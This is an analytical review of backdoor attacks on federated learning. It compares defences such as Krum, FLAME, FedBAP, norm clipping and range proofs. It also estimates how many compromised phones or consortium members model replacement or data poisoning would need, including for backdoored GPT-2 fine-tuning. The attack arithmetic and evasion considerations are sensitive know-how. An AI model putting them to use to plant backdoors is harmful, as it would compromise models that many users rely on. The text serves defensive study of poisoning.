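| Plain averaging | 97.9% | 91.3% | 100% | 85.8% |
| Krum | 1.3% | 94.0% | 10.4% | 44.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 56.1% | 20.5% | 99.7% | 78.8% |
| FLAME | 93.4% | 95.6% | 100% | 78.0% |
| FLIP | 4.4% | 8.6% | 100% | 86.0% |
| FedBAP | 1.6% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 90.0% |

The BadNets attack uses a fixed pixel pattern as its trigger. The defences FLIP and FedBAP both train clients on likely triggers. Krum stopped BadNets but lost nearly half the main-task accuracy, while FedBAP improved accuracy. FLAME failed against BadNets on CIFAR-10 but held attack success to 0.6% on CIFAR-100.

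The A3FL column shows a limit of defences that only filter or combine updates. A3FL optimises its trigger, and optimised triggers can partly fool even a clean model. Filtering updates can't remove this weakness because it doesn't come from a poisoned update. Training on such patterns can reduce it, which may partly explain FedBAP's advantage.

FedBAP kept attack success below 6% with up to 40% malicious clients, but Yan and colleagues used stronger settings for the harder attacks. Against A3FL with 40% malicious clients, the backdoor tended to return when the step size of the strength adjustment was below 3, and main-task accuracy fell noticeably when it was 4. A defender who doesn't know which attack is under way would have trouble choosing the right step size.

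These results are encouraging against repeated poisoning with pixel patterns, but Yan and colleagues did not test model replacement, so FedBAP's effect on a single scaled update is unknown. It is also unclear how the method would help against semantic or edge-case backdoors, which have no added pattern for clients to search for.

### Enforcing a bound on hidden updates

Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the updates, so it can't clip them one by one. Asking clients to clip their own updates wouldn't stop a malicious client, because it would ignore the request. Clipping the sum wouldn't solve this either, because one huge update could dominate the sum, and clipping would shrink the honest contributions along with the attacker's.

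A range proof offers a way out. It is a cryptographic proof that a hidden number lies within certain limits, and it reveals nothing else about the number. In outline, the protocol would work like this:

1. Each client commits to its update, which fixes the values without revealing them.
2. The client proves that the committed update respects the bound.
3. The server checks the proof and excludes any client whose proof fails.
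4. The protocol adds up the remaining updates and shows the server only their sum.

The protocol must also guarantee that the update in the sum is the one the client committed to. Otherwise a client could prove the bound for a short update and submit a long one.

Limiting each weight separately is simpler than limiting the length of the whole update, but looser. If each of 10 million weights may change by at most 0.001, the whole update can still have a length of about 3.2. Enforcing a limit on length requires the client to prove that the sum of the squared changes is within a limit.

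Sun noted in 2019 that range proofs could in principle enforce norm bounds, but that doing so with a reasonable amount of computation and communication was still an open problem. RoFL is a later protocol for this purpose, and Fenaux and colleagues now describe zero-knowledge proofs as an efficient way to implement norm bounds.

A range proof would stop single-shot replacement as effectively as ordinary clipping does, because no client could submit the large update that the attack needs. It would not stop slow poisoning, because a small poisoned update passes the same check as a small honest one. Fine-tuning, which also needs only the combined model, could remove some of what gets through. In tests by Fenaux and colleagues, adding fine-tuning to norm clipping raised the number of attackers needed from one in 20 to four in 20. The three combinations of defences that held against eight attackers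 all compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides.

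## How many clients would an attacker need in a deployed system?

Mathematically, model replacement requires only one compromised client in one round. But the server chooses which clients take part, and in a system with millions of phones it may never choose a particular one. In practice, an attacker needs enough compromised clients for the server to select at least one while a backdoor can still reach users. The server must also accept the scaled update.

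### The chance of selection

If the server picks m of its n clients at random in each round, the chance that it picks one particular client at least once in T rounds is

1 − (1 − m/n)^T

Suppose n = 10 million, m = 1,000 and T = 3,000, all within the typical ranges for phone applications. A single compromised client is then selected mT/n = 0.3 times on average and has a 26% chance of being selected at least once. An attacker with 100 clients can expect 30 selections in total, and ten clients are enough for a 95% chance of at least one. In a system with a billion clients and the same m and T, the attacker would need about 1,000 for the same chance.

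The attacker needs more clients if the backdoor has to work in the version that ships. Suppose that the engineer ships the model after round 3,000 and that the backdoor lasts 50 rounds without further poisoning. The shipped model would then contain a working backdoor only if one of the attacker's clients was selected in the last 50 rounds. The chance of this is 0.5% with one client and 39% with 100, and reaching 95% takes about 600 clients. If people use the model while training continues, as the 2018 paper assumes, a backdoor inserted in an earlier round can also affect them while it lasts.

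Laboratory systems are much smaller, so their servers select each client far more often:

| Setting | Clients | Selected per round | Average rounds between selections of one client | Chance of selection within 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| Wehbi and colleagues, traffic signs | 300 | 40 | 7.5 | Over 99.9% |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, Reddit | 83,293 | 100 | 833 | 11% |
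| Phone example above | 10 million | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% |

In single-shot experiments, the researchers also choose when the attacker takes part. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, started all their attacks after the model had converged. These experiments measure what happens once the server has selected an attacker at a good moment, but not how long the attacker would wait for that moment.

The formula assumes that every client is equally likely to take part. In practice, a phone that is always available to the server is more likely to be selected than an ordinary one. If a tenth of all phones were available at any given time but the attacker's phones were always available, the server would select each of the attacker's phones ten times as often as the formula predicts.

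### The repeated attacks of 2018

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested repeated attacks, varying the attacker's share of all clients and averaging backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of clients matched data poisoning with 20%. On word prediction, model replacement with 0.01% of clients reached a mean backdoor accuracy of 50%, while data poisoning needed 2.5% for a similar effect.

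The introduction to the same paper gives a different comparison for word prediction, with 8 compromised clients out of 80,000 for model replacement and 400 for data poisoning. Eight clients are 0.01%, which matches the results section, but 400 are 0.5%, not the 2.5% (2,000 clients) reported there. Data poisoning therefore needed either 50 or 250 times as many clients, depending on which figure is correct. In the abstract of the peer-reviewed version, Bagdasaryan and colleagues give neither number and claim only that replacement "greatly outperforms" data poisoning.

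The 50% figure is also higher than expected under random selection. With eight compromised clients, the server would select an attacker about once per 100 rounds on average, and in 38% of runs it would select none. If every run started without a backdoor and each backdoor worked perfectly until the end, mean accuracy would be about 36%. Reaching 50% would take about 13 compromised clients. The gap could be due to a small number of runs or to early selection of the attackers.

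Percentages from these experiments don't carry over directly to larger systems. On CIFAR-10, 1% of clients is a single client, the smallest attacker possible in that experiment. Without a limit on update size, the success of model replacement depends mainly on how often the server selects an attacker, which is the attacker's share of clients multiplied by the round size m. With larger rounds, an attacker with a smaller share of clients can therefore attack just as often. Larger rounds don't help data poisoning, because plain averaging gives the poisoned updates a combined weight equal to their share of the round.

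One can use this difference to convert the 2018 results to the example with 10 million clients and 1,000 per round. The conversion keeps the frequency of attack the same for replacement and the share of clients the same for data poisoning:

| Experiment | Attack | Share in the experiment | Attackers selected per round | Equivalent among 10 million clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Replacement | 1% | 0.1 | 1,000 |
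| CIFAR-10 | Data poisoning | 20% | 2 | 2 million |
| Reddit | Replacement | 0.01% | 0.01 | 100 |
| Reddit | Data poisoning, introduction | 0.5% | 0.5 | 50,000 |
| Reddit | Data poisoning, results section | 2.5% | 2.5 | 250,000 |

These equivalents are rough because they assume that backdoors fade at the same speed in both systems and that attackers know the right scaling factor. With 1,000 compromised clients, the server would also select two or more of them in about 14 of the 3,000 rounds, and they would overshoot X unless they divided the update between them.

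### What share could an attacker control?

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that research on poisoning assumes far too many compromised clients. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs federated systems on phones. The team considers up to 0.01% of clients realistic for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device, and up to 0.1% for data poisoning, which doesn't. The earlier studies they criticise assumed 20% to 50%. For an app with a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones.

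Their argument is based on cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and take control of their software, pay for access to a network of hijacked devices, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid malware scanners and Android's checks for abuse, and might need skilled engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with training software that changes often. Those engineers could instead steal login details or commit bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach a double-digit percentage of clients, but would probably be able to control the server too, a situation outside the usual threat model.

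The limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, so they are informed judgements rather than counts of compromised devices. The researchers assume that operators already stop one party from registering masses of fake clients. That may be reasonable for a large phone maker, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe crowd-sourced training frameworks that accept anyone, even people running modified software. They also argue that no system with millions of clients can ensure that they are all honest.

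Even if the 0.01% limit is right, it allows 1,000 compromised clients in a system of 10 million. That is more than the ten needed to make one selection likely, or the 600 needed to make one likely in the last 50 rounds. At $25 each, 1,000 phones would cost $25,000, although the engineering would probably cost much more. Cost is therefore a strong reason to doubt attacks that need a quarter of all clients, but a much weaker reason to doubt model replacement on a server that doesn't limit updates. The argument that criminals have better uses for hijacked phones applies to both attacks.

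Data poisoning is easier to carry out than model poisoning, but not by enough to offset the additional clients it needs. Shejwalkar and colleagues' limits allow ten times as many clients for data poisoning, but in the 2018 experiments it needed at least 20 times as many.

### How far the production study covers backdoors

Shejwalkar and colleagues include backdoors in their classification of attacks and their review of earlier work, but their experiments test only untargeted attacks, which try to lower accuracy on all inputs. They conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust at realistic shares of compromised clients, and they attribute this to the server picking no compromised clients in many rounds.

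In their handwriting experiment, the server selected 25 to 50 of 34,000 clients in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of clients were compromised, the server would be expected to select a malicious client one to three times in the whole run. That is very few for an attacker who wants to keep accuracy low throughout training, but a single-shot backdoor needs only one. They also note that, under plain averaging, one unbounded malicious update is enough to ruin the global model.

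Their measure of damage also suits backdoors poorly, because a backdoor should be judged by how the model behaves after the attack. They scored each run by the highest accuracy the global model reached in any round, so a model that performed well until an attack ruined it would still score well.

The size of the damage is uncertain even for untargeted attacks. According to the paper's introduction, model poisoning by 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy on the handwriting task from 83.4% to 73.4%, but the results section reports a loss of only about 2%. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 1,000 clients by default. Since 0.01% of that is a tenth of a client, the researchers presumably simulated the share indirectly.

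They also acknowledge that backdoor and untargeted attacks can behave very differently. They write that simply relabelling training data can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences, but has no effect as an untargeted attack even on an undefended system. Their study is good evidence that researchers should justify the number of clients they give an attacker, but it does not establish that deployed systems resist model replacement.

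Neither side of this dispute attacked a deployed system. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain that data from real federated systems are proprietary, so they simulated large systems with public datasets, as the 2018 researchers had done.

### How a limit on update size changes the number

The number of clients an attacker needs rises sharply once the server clips updates. Under plain averaging, a bound of M lets each compromised client move the model by at most M/m. If the attacker controls a share f of all clients, the server selects fm of them per round on average, and together they can move the model by at most

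fm × M/m = fM

The number of clients per round cancels out, so only the attacker's share matters. If honest training removes a fraction a of the backdoor's displacement in each round, repeated attacks can build it up to about fM/a on average. With M = 10, the ceilings are:

| Attacker's share of clients | 5% removed per round | 0.5% removed per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 2 |
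| 1% | 2 | 20 |

The "delicious" backdoor of 2018 needed a displacement of about 0.67. An attacker with 1% of clients could build that up at either speed of removal, but one with 0.01% could not at either. An attacker with 0.1% could do so only at the slower speed, so rare inputs would again favour the attacker because honest training overwrites their backdoors more slowly.

Attacking in a single round takes even more clients. In the 2018 test with clipping and noise, the attacker needed at least 50 of the 1,000 clients in one round. To have that many selected in an average round, it would need to control 5% of the population, or 500,000 of 10 million clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues call 5% a realistic threat because the system is designed for untrusted devices. That share is 500 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for model poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues' scepticism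 seems justified for a server that clips updates.

Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend norm clipping because it needs little more computation than plain averaging. In most of their tests with up to 1% of clients compromised, clipping kept the loss of accuracy below 1%. When they continued an attack by 0.1% of clients for 5,000 rounds, accuracy under clipping fell by less than 5%, while Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected. These attacks were again untargeted, so the results don't rule out the slow insertion of a backdoor for rare inputs.

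They also report that, in practice, federated applications used only plain averaging to aggregate updates. If so, an attacker in 2021 would often have faced a server with no rule designed to limit a scaled update. Operators may have added such limits since.

The same arithmetic applies when clients fine-tune a language model together, because their chance of selection doesn't depend on the kind of model. The long-lasting GPT-2 backdoors of Choe and colleagues came from 30 rounds of poisoning, not from a single replacement. An attacker in the phone example would need 0.1% of clients, or 10,000 phones, to average one compromised client per round for 30 consecutive rounds. Each selected phone would supply only a thousandth of the average, so those experiments are a poor guide to how many clients an attack on a large system would need or how strong it would be.

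### Does replacement require privileged access?

Wehbi and colleagues call model replacement less realistic than poisoning over many rounds. They cite Shejwalkar and colleagues, who did not test replacing a model with a backdoored one. Wehbi and colleagues also claim that model replacement typically requires privileged access and control over aggregation, but they cite no source for this.

The claim about aggregation contradicts the 2018 threat model, in which the attacker anticipates the server's averaging but does not control it. Wehbi and colleagues' formula for model replacement has no scaling factor. Without one, an attacker would probably need many clients in the same round or some control over the server, which may be why Wehbi and colleagues consider the attack so demanding.

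Nguyen and colleagues' single-shot attack needs only a scaled update from a selected client, but they may add to the confusion by describing their attacker as having "full access to the server".

An ordinary user cannot normally change the update that a keyboard app sends, so the attacker must get around the phone's protections to gain privileged access. This is much easier than gaining access to the operator's server, particularly if the attacker owns the phone. The attacker also needs a rough estimate of n/η.

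Checking the estimate is harder on real phones than in a simulation because, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, only the selected clients receive the latest global model. An attacker who adjusts the scaling factor by trial and error therefore sees the effect of each attempt only when the server next selects one of its clients. In the phone example, an attacker with 100 clients would wait about 100 rounds on average.

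Poisoning over many rounds doesn't require altering the software, but it requires far more clients. Wehbi and colleagues made up to 30% of participating clients malicious in their experiments, which is 300 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning. On a server without clipping, the attack that Wehbi and colleagues consider more realistic may therefore be harder to carry out.

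### Consortia of a few institutions

A consortium of banks or hospitals has between 2 and 100 clients, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues, and all of them take part in every round. A malicious member would therefore not have to wait to be selected near convergence. With ten equally weighted members and plain averaging, full replacement needs a scaling factor of only ten.

The obstacles here are legal and organisational. Members are identifiable, bound by contract and likely to run professionally maintained software. An attack would require members to collude in breach of contract, or someone to break into an institution and risk prosecution. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that model poisoning is impractical in this setting.

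Part of their argument is that the attacks they study are repeated, so an intruder would have to stay inside an institution's systems for a long time. They contrast this with large data breaches, which are brief and steal information without changing the infrastructure. This argument is weaker against single-shot replacement, which needs access in only one round, although the intruder would still have to alter an update rather than just copy data.

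The threat of being identified also depends on someone noticing the backdoor and tracing it. If the consortium uses secure aggregation, the server's records don't show which member sent the harmful update, so investigators would have to rely on the members' own records.

Customers of the institutions could also supply poisoned data. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated this with 50 institutions and gave each malicious customer up to 100 times the average amount of data. The attacks had no impact even under plain averaging, whether the malicious customers were spread evenly or concentrated in a few institutions. But this test also measured overall accuracy, and a backdoor for rare inputs might need much less influence over the model.

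Members may have their own reasons to attack. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of competing companies that train a recommendation model together, one of which wants it to favour its own products. They also tested eight independent attackers, each with its own trigger and target, who replaced the model one after another, ten rounds apart. Each backdoor worked almost perfectly at first, but its accuracy had usually fallen to nearly zero by the time the next attacker acted. On Tiny-ImageNet, main-task accuracy ended at 0.5%, the same as random guessing among 200 classes.
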